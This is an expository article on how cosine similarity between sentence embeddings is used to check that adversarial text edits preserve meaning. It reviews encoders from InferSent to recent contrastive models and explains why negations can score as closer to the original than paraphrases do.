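# Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings as a distance for adversarial text

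## Why adversarial examples in text need a measure of meaning

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer although the right answer has not changed. The best-known cases are photographs with faint added noise, but a spam filter, a sentiment classifier or a translation system can also fail on a sentence after an attacker swaps a word or two. With text, someone has to check that the new sentence still means what the old one meant, because otherwise the model may have been right to change its answer. Human checking is slow and expensive, and an attack may try many variants of every sentence. Researchers therefore often use a sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a fixed-length vector, and take the cosine of the angle between the two sentences' vectors as a score of how close their meanings are.

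*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition, which counts as an adversarial example any input that someone crafts on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. This definition does not require the change to be small, but it does require some notion of a mistake. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) supplies one by comparing the model's output with that of an oracle, an ideal judge who knows the right output for any input. If f is the target model (the model that the attack tries to fool) and O is the oracle, an altered input x′ is adversarial when f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

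Occasionally the oracle's answer for an altered input is already known, since disguised malware, for example, is still malware. Usually it is unknown, because a dataset has human labels for the original inputs but not for the variants that an attack creates. The customary workaround, described by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, is to start from an input that the model gets right, allow only a small change, and count any change in the output as an error.

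The workaround relies on an unstated assumption, which Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) make explicit in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*. Their definition has three conditions: the model's answer changes, the oracle's answer stays the same, and the two inputs are close together in the space of features that the oracle uses. Most earlier papers stated only the first condition and some version of the third. The second then follows only if the oracle almost never gives different answers to inputs that close, which the earlier papers assumed.

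### Pixels and words

For images, it is workable to assume that a small change leaves the content the same. The change is usually measured by a norm on pixel values, such as the largest amount by which any one pixel has moved, and below some bound the two images look the same to a person. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) cites the standard example of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after noise is added, though people still clearly see a panda.

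Even so, two images can be close in pixel distance and show different things. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also took a model that was proven, for 87% of test digits, to keep its answer under any change within a certain pixel bound, and then edited digits by hand within that bound. The model agreed with human labellers on 12% of the results, because it kept its original answers, as guaranteed, after the edits had turned the images into different digits.

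Text has no equivalent of a faint layer of noise. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) observes that two different strings of words are never entirely indistinguishable. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) notes one exception, invisible characters and near-identical letters. In tests reported in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), messages with such characters survived transmission and looked identical on Android and iOS phones. A reader who compares the two versions can see any other kind of edit.

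Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attacks that must be undetectable from attacks that only have to preserve the content, such as a pirate stream of a boxing match, whose viewers will tolerate odd cropping as long as they can watch the fight. Most attacks on text are of the second kind, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the content survives. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with a version that has Tadakatsu and 1881 instead, which uses nearly the same words but states a different fact. They describe image models as overly sensitive to changes that don't affect meaning, and reading systems as overly stable under changes that affect it a lot.

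Attacking a model is trivial if nobody checks meaning. Xu and colleagues point out that one could "fool" a sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful". Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, make the same point about translation, where "he's very friendly" would count as a valid alteration of "he's very adversarial". Published attacks have had this problem too. Some search for trigger words that change a model's output on almost any input they are attached to. In natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes that such triggers also change the meaning of the input, so the model's new answer is correct.

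Morris and colleagues build on the categories of Gilmer and colleagues and sort the demands on an altered text into four kinds, each with a line of Shakespeare that violates it:

- Semantics: the meaning must survive. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" fails.
- Grammaticality: the edit must not bring in errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- Overlap: the characters must not differ too much, which rules out spellings like "5umm3r's".
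- Non-suspicion: the text must look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" would make a reader of the sonnets wonder.

Which of these constraints apply depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while someone sharing an illegal PDF doesn't need to hide the changes, because the people who download it know it has been tampered with and do not mind. But only the semantics constraint is meant to keep the correct answer the same, so it needs the most trustworthy measurement.

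### Four yardsticks on one sentence

A sentence's embedding is the vector that an encoder produces for it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Henderson and colleagues used the encoder InferSent, which Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* and trained on natural language inference (NLI) pairs. Each pair has a premise, which is assumed to be true, and a hypothesis, which may or may not be true (*A Comprehensive Survey of Sentence Representations*, 2023). In semantic textual similarity (STS) tests, people rate how alike two sentences are, typically from 0 (different topics) to 5 (fully equivalent), and a good encoder's scores should rise and fall with those ratings.

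*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) groups the available measures into families: edit distances, which count the word or character operations needed to turn one text into the other; overlap scores such as BLEU; and distances between embeddings. Attack papers often also report the number of changed words. All of these measures can be tried on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took it from an STS benchmark and used nine recent encoders to compare it with a paraphrase and with its negation. The table adds two harmless one-word swaps.

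| Altered sentence | Words edited | Characters edited | BLEU | Cosine, nine encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear DNA may help **combat** obesity | 1 | 5 | 0.64 | not measured |
| Polar bear DNA **might** help fight obesity | 1 | 4 | 0 | not measured |
| Polar bear DNA may **not** help fight obesity | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Polar bear **study** may **boost** fight **against** obesity | 3 | 18 | 0 | 0.82 to 0.95 |

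Counting edits gets nowhere. The "not" is one word, like either synonym, and in characters it is a smaller edit than "combat".

BLEU computes the share of one-, two-, three- and four-word runs in the altered sentence that also occur in the original, separately for each length. It then multiplies the geometric mean of the four shares by a penalty for short texts, which does not apply here. For the negation, the shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. Their product is 1/16, whose fourth root is 0.5. "Combat" scores higher, as it should, but only because it is near the end of the sentence and breaks fewer runs. "Might" is in the middle and breaks every run of four, so its score is zero. Researchers who apply BLEU to short texts add a small constant to avoid such zeros, as *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) does. With a constant of 0.1 in place of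 the zero count, "might" scores 0.27, still far below the negation.

An encoder should do better because it can learn that "combat" and "fight" have similar meanings, but the nine encoders in Cao's test did not do better on this sentence. Eight scored the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave both the same score, even though people had rated the paraphrase 0.96 on a scale up to 1. One sentence is weak evidence, but similar examples are easy to find. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tested an encoder called SONAR on a long sentence about grant funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

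Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, attributes the pattern to how people write. Negating a sentence adds a word and keeps the rest, while paraphrasing it replaces nearly everything. In the test sentences, the natural reversal and the original shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, compared with about 6% for the faithful full rewrite. Any measure that responds mostly to wording will therefore tend to make the reversal look like the smaller change. In one pair from the audit, the sentences began "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", and their cosine similarity was 0.9608.

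Simple overlap scores still carry some information about meaning. Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of original and attacked French sentences. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with BLEU and at 0.59 with chrF, which compares runs of characters and so penalizes typos less. Morris and colleagues judge that sentence encoders track human opinion better than overlap scores do, which helps to explain why cosine became a common check on meaning in this field. It is still common today. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares its attack with older ones on semantic similarity and on the number of words changed. Some authors now require more than a score. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) requires a rewrite to reach a similarity threshold and also pass a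 separate yes-or-no check that its core assertion is the same.

### From a similarity score to a verdict

A similarity constraint accepts an altered text only if its similarity to the original reaches a set threshold. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) writes the cosine version as "accept if cos(e(q), e(c)) ≥ τ", where e is the encoder and τ the threshold, and contrasts it with an exacting user's requirement that q and c express the same proposition. Drawing a conclusion about the target model from this formula requires three premises.

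1. If an alteration preserves the meaning, it preserves the right answer.
2. A high cosine similarity shows that the alteration has preserved the meaning.
3. One threshold can mark "high" for all texts.

Conclusion: a target model that answered the original correctly, and whose answer changes on an altered text above the threshold, has made an error.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt must be about a premise. Premise 2 is half of what one might call the closeness assumption, that sentences with similar meanings have nearby embeddings and vice versa. The polar bear example counts against it, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites work by Hou and colleagues in which 56.5% of the attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. Premise 3 looks fragile for a simpler reason, which is that a "not" makes up a seventh of a seven-word sentence but a much smaller share of a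 paragraph.

A similarity constraint doesn't need to be a perfect distance, which would always place inputs with the same right answer nearer to each other than inputs with different right answers. Tramèr and colleagues showed that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new input by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour. A similarity constraint only has to be right about the texts it accepts. If it accepted only exact copies, it would never be wrong, but it would also rule out every attack. The proof does not show how far a constraint can be loosened before it wrongly accepts too many texts, which is what matters in practice.

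### When the meaning stays and the answer changes

Premise 1 is nearly a truism for many tasks. Whether a review is favourable, or whether one sentence entails another, depends on what the text means, so two texts with the same meaning have the same correct answer.

Morris and colleagues give a case where this fails. When the task is to classify passages as Modern or Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" may well preserve the meaning, since the words are synonyms, but it can change the correct label from Modern to Early Modern. A classifier that changes its answer in that case is correct. The same problem arises in any task that depends on wording, such as identifying a text's author or judging its grammar. A better encoder would not help, because it would score meaning more accurately and so accept such edits more readily. This failure is easy to predict, because whoever sets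 up the test knows what the labels stand for. Premise 1 can therefore be kept by restricting which tasks one may use.

An alteration can also change a text's meaning without changing the right answer, and Jia and Liang built their attack on this. They added a sentence at the end of a paragraph, and this sentence resembled the question but did not answer it. The average F1 score of sixteen reading systems, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the right one on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A constraint that strictly required the meaning to stay the same would exclude these examples, though they expose real errors.

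Whether the correct answers stayed the same in that experiment is open to dispute. Human readers' scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, and Henderson and colleagues cite this as evidence that people sometimes changed their answers. Jia and Liang attribute much of the drop to ordinary mistakes, because the attack kept the worst result from up to five versions of each paragraph, which gave readers up to five chances to make one. With a single added sentence, picked at random, people scored 89.2. That figure seems fairer, though it still shows that using people in place of the oracle adds noise.

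Premise 1 is harder to defend for borderline texts. Henderson and colleagues note that if a sentence sits on the border between two sentiments, a small change may validly shift its label. Xu and colleagues give a word pair that could do this, "good" and "tolerable". The swap counts against premise 1 only if "preserves the meaning" allows small differences, since "tolerable" does not mean quite the same as "good". In practice nobody requires an exact match, because few synonyms match exactly, human raters answer on a scale, and any threshold below 1 leaves room for small shifts. Under this looser standard, premise 1 fails wherever a text lies close enough to the line between two answers.

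How often that happens in a random sample of reviews may not matter much, because attacks search for inputs on which a small edit changes the target model's answer. If the model is reasonably accurate, many of those inputs are probably lukewarm reviews that human readers would also hesitate over. On those reviews, a looser threshold will lead an evaluation to count more legitimate changes of label as the model's mistakes.

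## How InferSent and later encoders turn a sentence into a vector

Whether a high cosine is good evidence that two sentences mean the same thing depends on the encoder, especially on what it was trained to do. Henderson and colleagues used InferSent, which dates from 2017 and has since been replaced by much better encoders. It is still worth describing in detail because it is simple enough to follow from word to vector, and because its training does not directly involve the cosine.

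Conneau and colleagues start from GloVe, a published table that gives each word a vector of 300 numbers. GloVe's makers computed these numbers from a huge collection of web text so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. InferSent uses the table without adjusting it.

The word vectors then go through a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers at each word. InferSent has two of them, one running from left to right and the other from right to left, each with a list of 2,048 numbers. Together they give 4,096 numbers for every position in the sentence, which depend on the word at that position and the words before and after it.

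A four-word sentence now has four such lists, and a twenty-word sentence has twenty. To get a vector of fixed length, InferSent keeps only the largest value in each dimension:

uⱼ = max(h₁ⱼ, h₂ⱼ, …, hₙⱼ)

Here h₁ⱼ is the jth number at the first word, n is the number of words, and u is the sentence embedding. Suppose the seventh dimension has the values 0.1, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4 at the four words of "The movie was great". The seventh number of the embedding is then 0.6, and the other three values don't affect it. An extra word changes a dimension only if it produces a new maximum or changes the old one, so many of the 4,096 numbers can stay almost the same.

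### Training on entailment and contradiction

The LSTMs start with random weights, and everything they learn comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). It contains 570,000 English sentence pairs that people wrote and labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. InferSent encodes the premise as u and the hypothesis as v, using the same encoder for both but without letting either sentence influence the other's vector. A classifier then receives four blocks of numbers side by side:

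(u, v, |u − v|, u ∗ v)

The third block holds the absolute difference in each dimension and the fourth holds the product, for a total of 16,384 numbers across the four blocks. The classifier passes these through a hidden layer of 512 units and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. Training adjusts the classifier and the encoder together to raise the probability of the correct label. After training, one keeps only the encoder.

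This procedure rewards the encoder only for making the three labels easy to tell apart, not for giving paraphrases a high cosine or contradictions a low one. The entries of the product block do add up to the dot product of u and v, and dividing that sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives the cosine. But the classifier can give each entry its own weight, including a negative one, while the cosine weights all entries equally.

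Cosine similarity can score a contradiction as closer to the original sentence than a paraphrase is. In an invented example with four dimensions, the original is (3, 3, 3, 1), the paraphrase is (4, 1, 3, 1) and the contradiction is (3, 3, 3, −1). The cosine with the original is 0.91 for the paraphrase and 0.93 for the contradiction. The fourth entry of the product block is 1 for the paraphrase and −1 for the contradiction, so a classifier that gives this entry a large weight will separate them easily. The embedding contains this difference, but the three dimensions unrelated to the contradiction outweigh it in the cosine.

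Results on SICK-R, a dataset in which people rated how related two sentences are, suggest that something like this happens in practice. Conneau and colleagues trained a small model on the same four blocks to predict the ratings, and its predictions correlated with them at 0.885. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, later used only the cosine of InferSent's embeddings and got 0.66. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. The small model was also trained on ratings from the same dataset. Still, these differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 0.2.

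### What InferSent's results showed

InferSent chose the correct label for 84.5% of the SNLI test pairs, the best result among the seven architectures that Conneau and colleagues compared. They were more interested in transfer, which means using the finished embeddings for other tasks. For most of these tasks, such as judging film reviews or sorting questions by type, they trained a simple classifier on the embeddings, so these tests did not use cosine similarity either.

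The exception was STS14, a set of sentence pairs from news, forums and image descriptions. In one pair, an ammonia leak "kills 15" in one sentence and "kills at least 15" in the other, and people rated their similarity 4.6 out of 5. Conneau and colleagues compared the cosine directly with these ratings and found a Pearson correlation of 0.68 and a Spearman correlation of 0.65. Adding a second inference corpus, MultiNLI, to the training data raised these to 0.70 and 0.67. SkipThought, an earlier encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences, had reached a Pearson correlation of only 0.29, or 0.44 in an improved version. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the difference and product blocks brought "a notion of distance" into InferSent's training. This is plausible, and it means that the cosine of InferSent's embeddings is informative, but only as a by-product of that training.

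By cosine similarity, InferSent did better than a plain average of the GloVe vectors it starts from, but no better than the best word averages, despite its two LSTMs and half a million labelled training pairs. The plain average, which ignores word order, scored 0.54 and 0.56 on the same test pairs. SIF, which averages GloVe vectors but gives rarer words more weight, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.69, and Paragram-phrase, which averages word vectors trained on paraphrases, reached 0.71.

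The comparison of architectures also showed that a better score on SNLI does not always bring better transfer. Two of the seven architectures were inner attention, which learns which words to concentrate on, and BiLSTM-Mean, which is like InferSent but averages over positions instead of taking the maximum. Inner attention was more accurate than BiLSTM-Mean on the SNLI test pairs (82.5% against 78.2%) but less accurate on average across the transfer tasks (82.1% against 83.1%). Conneau and colleagues attribute this to over-specialization, because inner attention can select only the parts of a sentence that help with SNLI, while averaging keeps some information from every position. Similarly, the embeddings transferred less well when they switched to a training algorithm that learned SNLI in half the time.

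The one-point loss in transfer is small, and the explanation for it is only a hypothesis. It matters more that a lead of over four points on the training task gave no benefit on other tasks. Checking whether an attack has preserved a sentence's meaning is also a transfer task, because nobody trained InferSent to do it.

### Bringing the cosine into the training

The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE; Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) produces vectors of 512 numbers and comes in two variants. The more accurate one is a transformer, a network that computes each word's representation using all the other words at once. The faster one averages the vectors of words and word pairs and passes the result through another network. Both are trained on several tasks together, including classifying sentence pairs from SNLI, predicting neighbouring sentences, and matching a remark in a conversation with its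 reply.

*Learning Semantic Textual Similarity from Conversations* (2018) describes how to match a remark with its reply. An encoder turns the remark into u and the reply into v, and an additional network turns v into v′. The score is the dot product of u and v′, and training raises it for the true reply relative to the other replies in the same batch. A dot product is close to a cosine, but this score compares a remark with a transformed reply, not two remarks. "How old are you?" and "What is your age?" should still end up close together because the same replies suit both. On the STS benchmark, a widely used collection of sentence pairs rated for similarity, Cer and colleagues report Pearson correlations of 0.782 for the transformer and 0.719 for the averaging variant. They compared embeddings by angle, which worked slightly better for them than the raw cosine.

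Sentence-BERT starts from BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. BERT can compare two sentences very well if it processes them together, but then every pair needs its own run. Reimers and Gurevych estimate that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs and 65 hours, compared with about five seconds if each sentence has its own embedding. This speed makes embeddings attractive for attacks that test many variants of a text. Comparing separate embeddings is somewhat less accurate, however. After the same training, BERT scored 0.883 on the STS benchmark when it processed both sentences together, while Sentence-BERT scored 0.854.

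Reimers and Gurevych trained the standard version of Sentence-BERT on NLI labels, using a classifier that receives (u, v, |u − v|). This method is close to InferSent's and likewise does not use the cosine in training. They trained another version on the cosine directly, by minimizing the squared difference between the cosine of two embeddings and the human rating of the pair. Adding this second kind of training raised the correlation on the STS benchmark from 0.770 to 0.854.

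An encoder trained in this way learns its raters' idea of similarity. Reimers and Gurevych also tested encoders on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where raters counted two arguments as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. The cosine similarity of InferSent's embeddings had a correlation of 0.27 with these ratings, compared with 0.43 for a simple measure of shared words. Sentence-BERT reached 0.74 after training on such pairs, but only 0.51 on a topic absent from its training data.

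### Contrastive training

Most later encoders use contrastive training, which pulls related sentences together and pushes others apart. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, give a version that relies on the same kind of NLI data as InferSent. For each premise they take one hypothesis that it entails and one that contradicts it. If h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the embeddings of the three sentences, the loss for one premise, which training tries to make small, is

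loss = −log( exp(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ [exp(cos(h, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(cos(h, hⱼ⁻)/τ)] )

The sum runs over all the hypotheses in the batch, including those that belong to other premises. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much small differences matter.

In a batch of two premises with τ = 0.05, the first premise might have a cosine of 0.8 with its entailed hypothesis, 0.9 with its contradiction, and 0.2 with each of the other premise's two hypotheses. Dividing by τ gives 16, 18, 4 and 4, so the fraction is e¹⁶/(e¹⁶ + e¹⁸ + 2e⁴), or about 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. If training lowers the contradiction's cosine to 0.7, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Unlike the earlier training methods, this one penalizes an encoder for placing a contradiction closer to the premise than an entailed sentence.

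This works only if the batch includes the contradictions. Without them, the loss in the example would be about 0.000006 from the start, because the entailed hypothesis only has to score higher than an unrelated sentence. Researchers call such difficult counterexamples hard negatives. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding hard negatives raised the correlation on the development set of the STS benchmark from 0.849 to 0.862.

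The loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding 0.1 to all four values would not change it, and no particular cosine comes to stand for "same meaning". This makes a single threshold for all texts harder to defend. The loss also shrinks quickly as the contradiction's cosine falls. With the contradiction at 0.5 and the entailed sentence still at 0.8, the loss is already down to 0.0025, so lowering the contradiction's cosine further barely reduces it.

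The table gives Spearman correlations between cosines and human ratings, averaged over the same seven STS datasets. Reimers and Gurevych measured the first four, and Gao and colleagues measured the last.

| Encoder | What training does to the cosine | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | No training on sentences | 0.61 |
| InferSent | Nothing directly | 0.65 |
| USE | Raises a related score for remarks and their replies | 0.71 |
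| Sentence-BERT, NLI labels only | Nothing directly | 0.75 |
| SimCSE with NLI data | Raises it for entailment, lowers it for contradiction | 0.82 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both encoders start from the same size of BERT and are trained on the same two NLI corpora, so the difference of 0.07 is probably due mostly to the contrastive loss. Much of the difference between InferSent and Sentence-BERT comes from BERT.

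In a side experiment, Gao and colleagues trained an encoder on contradictions as if they were paraphrases, pulling each premise towards a sentence that contradicts it. Its cosines still correlated with the human ratings at 0.776. A premise and its contradiction usually share a topic, and an encoder can apparently get most of its score on this test by recognizing topics. This is a reason to be cautious about STS scores, because an encoder can score well even when its training is the opposite of what a similarity constraint needs.

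### The encoders of 2025 and 2026

Today's leading encoders keep the contrastive loss but build on large language models instead of BERT. Researchers compare them on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, and on its successor *MMTEB*, which has more than 500 tasks in ten categories and over 250 languages. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) presents the model that led the multilingual leaderboard in October 2025. Microsoft (2026) reported that its Harrier model had taken first place by 6 April 2026. According to the model card of *harrier-oss-v1*, the largest version has 27 billion parameters, produces vectors of 5,376 numbers and scores 74.3 out of 100 on the multilingual benchmark. The leaderboard reproduced in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* lists it as 78% "zero-shot", which means its training included data from about a fifth of the benchmark's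 tasks. Several of its closest rivals were listed at 99%.

Users of Microsoft's Harrier encoder are supposed to put a one-sentence description of the task in front of each query, and Microsoft warns that results get worse without it. The same sentence therefore has one embedding for web search and another for judging similarity. Anyone who uses such an encoder to compare an altered text with the original has to choose a description first, and the cosine depends on that choice.

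*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a current training recipe. The model, from Google, is much smaller, using 271 million parameters for text, and scores 61.36 on the multilingual benchmark and 68.46 on the English one. It first learns to copy the embeddings of a larger model, then trains with a contrastive loss that includes hard negatives. Because this loss does not fix the scale of the cosine, the recipe adds two kinds of penalty. The first penalizes the squared dot product of random pairs, which pushes their cosines towards 0 and counteracts embeddings' tendency to crowd into a narrow cone. The second applies small penalties to the cosines of matching pairs and hard negatives, and is meant to make scores more usable for tasks with a threshold.

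These additions are useful for a similarity constraint, but the training pairs are less well suited to it. Many come from web search and question answering, where a question should lie close to a passage that answers it. A high cosine can then mean that one text is relevant to the other, even if their meanings differ. Retrieval leaderboards rank models by how well they capture this relevance. Oldridge (2026) reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* that the Nemotron family held the top position on one such leaderboard, RTEB, on 30 November 2026, but that ranking does not establish how well the models' cosines reflect whether two texts mean the same thing.

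Semantic textual similarity (STS) is the part of MTEB closest to what attack research needs. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) tested 26 encoders on ten of the benchmark's STS tasks. Seven of these are the datasets in the table above, one is biomedical and two are multilingual. The score is the Spearman correlation between the cosine and the human ratings, multiplied by 100. Qwen3-Embedding-4B came first with 88.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model that could read both sentences together and state a rating, scored 88.5. Since reading the sentences together did not raise the score, the remaining errors may be largely noise in the human ratings, in which case the test can no longer be used to distinguish the best encoders.

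Because a Spearman correlation depends only on ranking, an encoder whose cosines all lay between 0.90 and 0.99 could get a perfect score. The STS pairs also range from unrelated to equivalent, so much of the score comes from coarse distinctions, but a similarity constraint has to distinguish between nearly identical sentences. This helps explain how recent encoders can do so well on STS and still place the negated polar bear sentence closer to the original than the paraphrase is. Other MTEB tasks require a yes-or-no decision on each pair. An attack researcher has to set the threshold for such a decision in advance, but the MTEB evaluation picks the best one afterwards, on the test data, as El Assadi and colleagues note.

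A high overall rank also does not guarantee a good similarity score. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) points out that no model leads on every type of task and that the order depends on how one combines the scores. In El Assadi and colleagues' comparison, the encoder SFR-2 had the best classification score (90.8) but scored only 77.9 on STS, far behind the leaders.

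Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, ran a test closer to an attack. They had a language model paraphrase, shorten, expand or translate the benchmark texts, then scored eleven encoders on 19 English datasets. Scores fell by 8.4 points on average, or by 4.6 without the translations. Some of that drop may reflect real changes in meaning, since 12% of people's ratings of STS pairs moved by more than one point on the five-point scale after paraphrasing.

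Frank and Afli also asked people to rate individual rewrites from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with the cosine distance between each rewrite and its original under a recent encoder, Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small. For most kinds of rewrite the correlation was about −0.2, so better rewrites were barely closer to the original than worse ones. The ratings fell in a narrow range, averaging about 4, which weakens any correlation. They also covered both whether the rewrite made the intended change and whether it kept the meaning. But a similarity constraint is applied in much the same narrow range, where most alterations are acceptable, and there the distance did little to distinguish the bad ones.

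## What cosine similarity measures and what it leaves out

When a similarity score is misleading, the fault may lie in the embeddings or in the formula that compares them. For two embeddings u and v with d dimensions, the formula is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If θ is the angle between u and v, two distances follow:

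cosine distance = 1 − cos θ

angular distance = θ/π, with θ in radians

The vectors u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (4, 2, 4) have a dot product of 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 and lengths of 3 and 6, so their cosine similarity is 16/18, or 0.889. Their cosine distance is 0.111. The angle between them is 27.3 degrees, which gives an angular distance of 0.151.

Doubling v would not change these numbers, because the factor of two cancels. Cosine similarity therefore discards any information an encoder expresses through a vector's length. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) states formally that angular distance treats all positive multiples of a vector as the same point.

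All three measures rank pairs in the same order, so one can convert a minimum cosine into a maximum angle without changing which pairs pass. But they space the pairs differently. Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) derives that cosine distance is roughly θ²/2 for small angles, so it grows very slowly at first. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are 8.1 degrees apart, which is 9% of the way to a right angle when measured by angle but 1% when measured by cosine distance.

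### Cosine distance is not a metric

A distance is a metric only if it satisfies the triangle inequality, which requires that going through an intermediate point is never shorter than going directly. Cosine distance violates this for unit vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Each of the two steps has a cosine distance of 0.293, for a total of 0.586, while the distance from the first vector to the last is 1.

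| Angle | Cosine | Cosine distance | Angular distance | One minus the absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.25 | 0.293 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 135° | −0.707 | 1.707 | 0.75 | 0.293 |
| 180° | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For unit vectors, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so cosine distance (1 − cos θ) is half the squared straight-line distance. Squared distances can violate the triangle inequality, even for points on a line. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives the example of the points 0, 1 and 2, where the squared distance is 1 for each step but 4 from 0 to 2. Taking the square root of cosine distance restores the inequality, as *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) points out. For unit vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the two steps are then 0.541 each, and their sum of 1.082 exceeds the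 direct distance of 1.

Angular distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, since the two shorter distances of 0.25 add up to exactly the longer one, 0.5. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) proves that a function of the angle that starts at zero and curves upwards breaks the triangle inequality, while one that rises in a straight line or flattens out preserves it.

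Cosine distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which matters when someone adds distances or divides by them. If ten successive edits each leave a cosine of 0.99 with the previous version, the ten cosine distances sum to 0.10, but the final version is 0.85 from the original if all the edits turn the vector in the same direction. The angular distances (the angles divided by π) add up correctly, to 0.45. Angles also limit how far apart two altered versions of one text can be. If both have a cosine of 0.95 with the original, their cosine with each other is at least 0.805.

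The name also causes confusion. *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016) notes that "cosine distance" has no single meaning in work on metric spaces, where some authors use it for a function of the angle.

A further variant takes the absolute value of the cosine before subtracting it from one. Opposite vectors then have a distance of 0, as if they were identical, and vectors at a right angle are the farthest apart. This suits data in which a strong negative correlation is as informative as a positive one, but there is no such reason to use it for sentences. The variant also still violates the triangle inequality for vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Henderson and colleagues use it in their measure of adversarial gain. Taking the absolute value probably does little harm in practice, because Gao and colleagues found that the cosines between sentence embeddings are mostly positive.

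### How length hides a single word

Suppose that a sentence embedding is the average of n word vectors, that every word vector has length 1, and that the vectors of any two different words are perpendicular. The last assumption is plausible because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Let s be the original embedding and s′ the embedding after one word is replaced with an unrelated one.

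Multiplying out s · s′ gives n² products of word vectors, each divided by n². The n − 1 shared words contribute 1 each and everything else contributes 0, so s · s′ = (n − 1)/n². By the same reasoning, the squared length of each embedding is n/n², or 1/n. Dividing the first by the second gives

cos(s, s′) = (n − 1)/n

Swapping one word gives a cosine of 0.95 in a 20-word text and 0.995 in a 200-word text. Ten swaps in a 200-word text also give 0.95. The formula does not account for which word changed, so replacing "approved" with "rejected" lowers the cosine no more than changing a detail no reader would care about.

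Inserting a word lowers the cosine even less, to √(n/(n + 1)). Adding "not" to the seven-word sentence about polar bears gives 0.935, and the nine encoders in Cao's test gave 0.93 to 0.97. If two texts with n and m words share k of them, and no word repeats, the cosine is k/√(nm), which measures only word overlap. The paraphrase of the polar bear sentence shares five words with it, which gives 0.67. The real encoders gave 0.82 to 0.95, so their embeddings did reflect that some of the different words were related.

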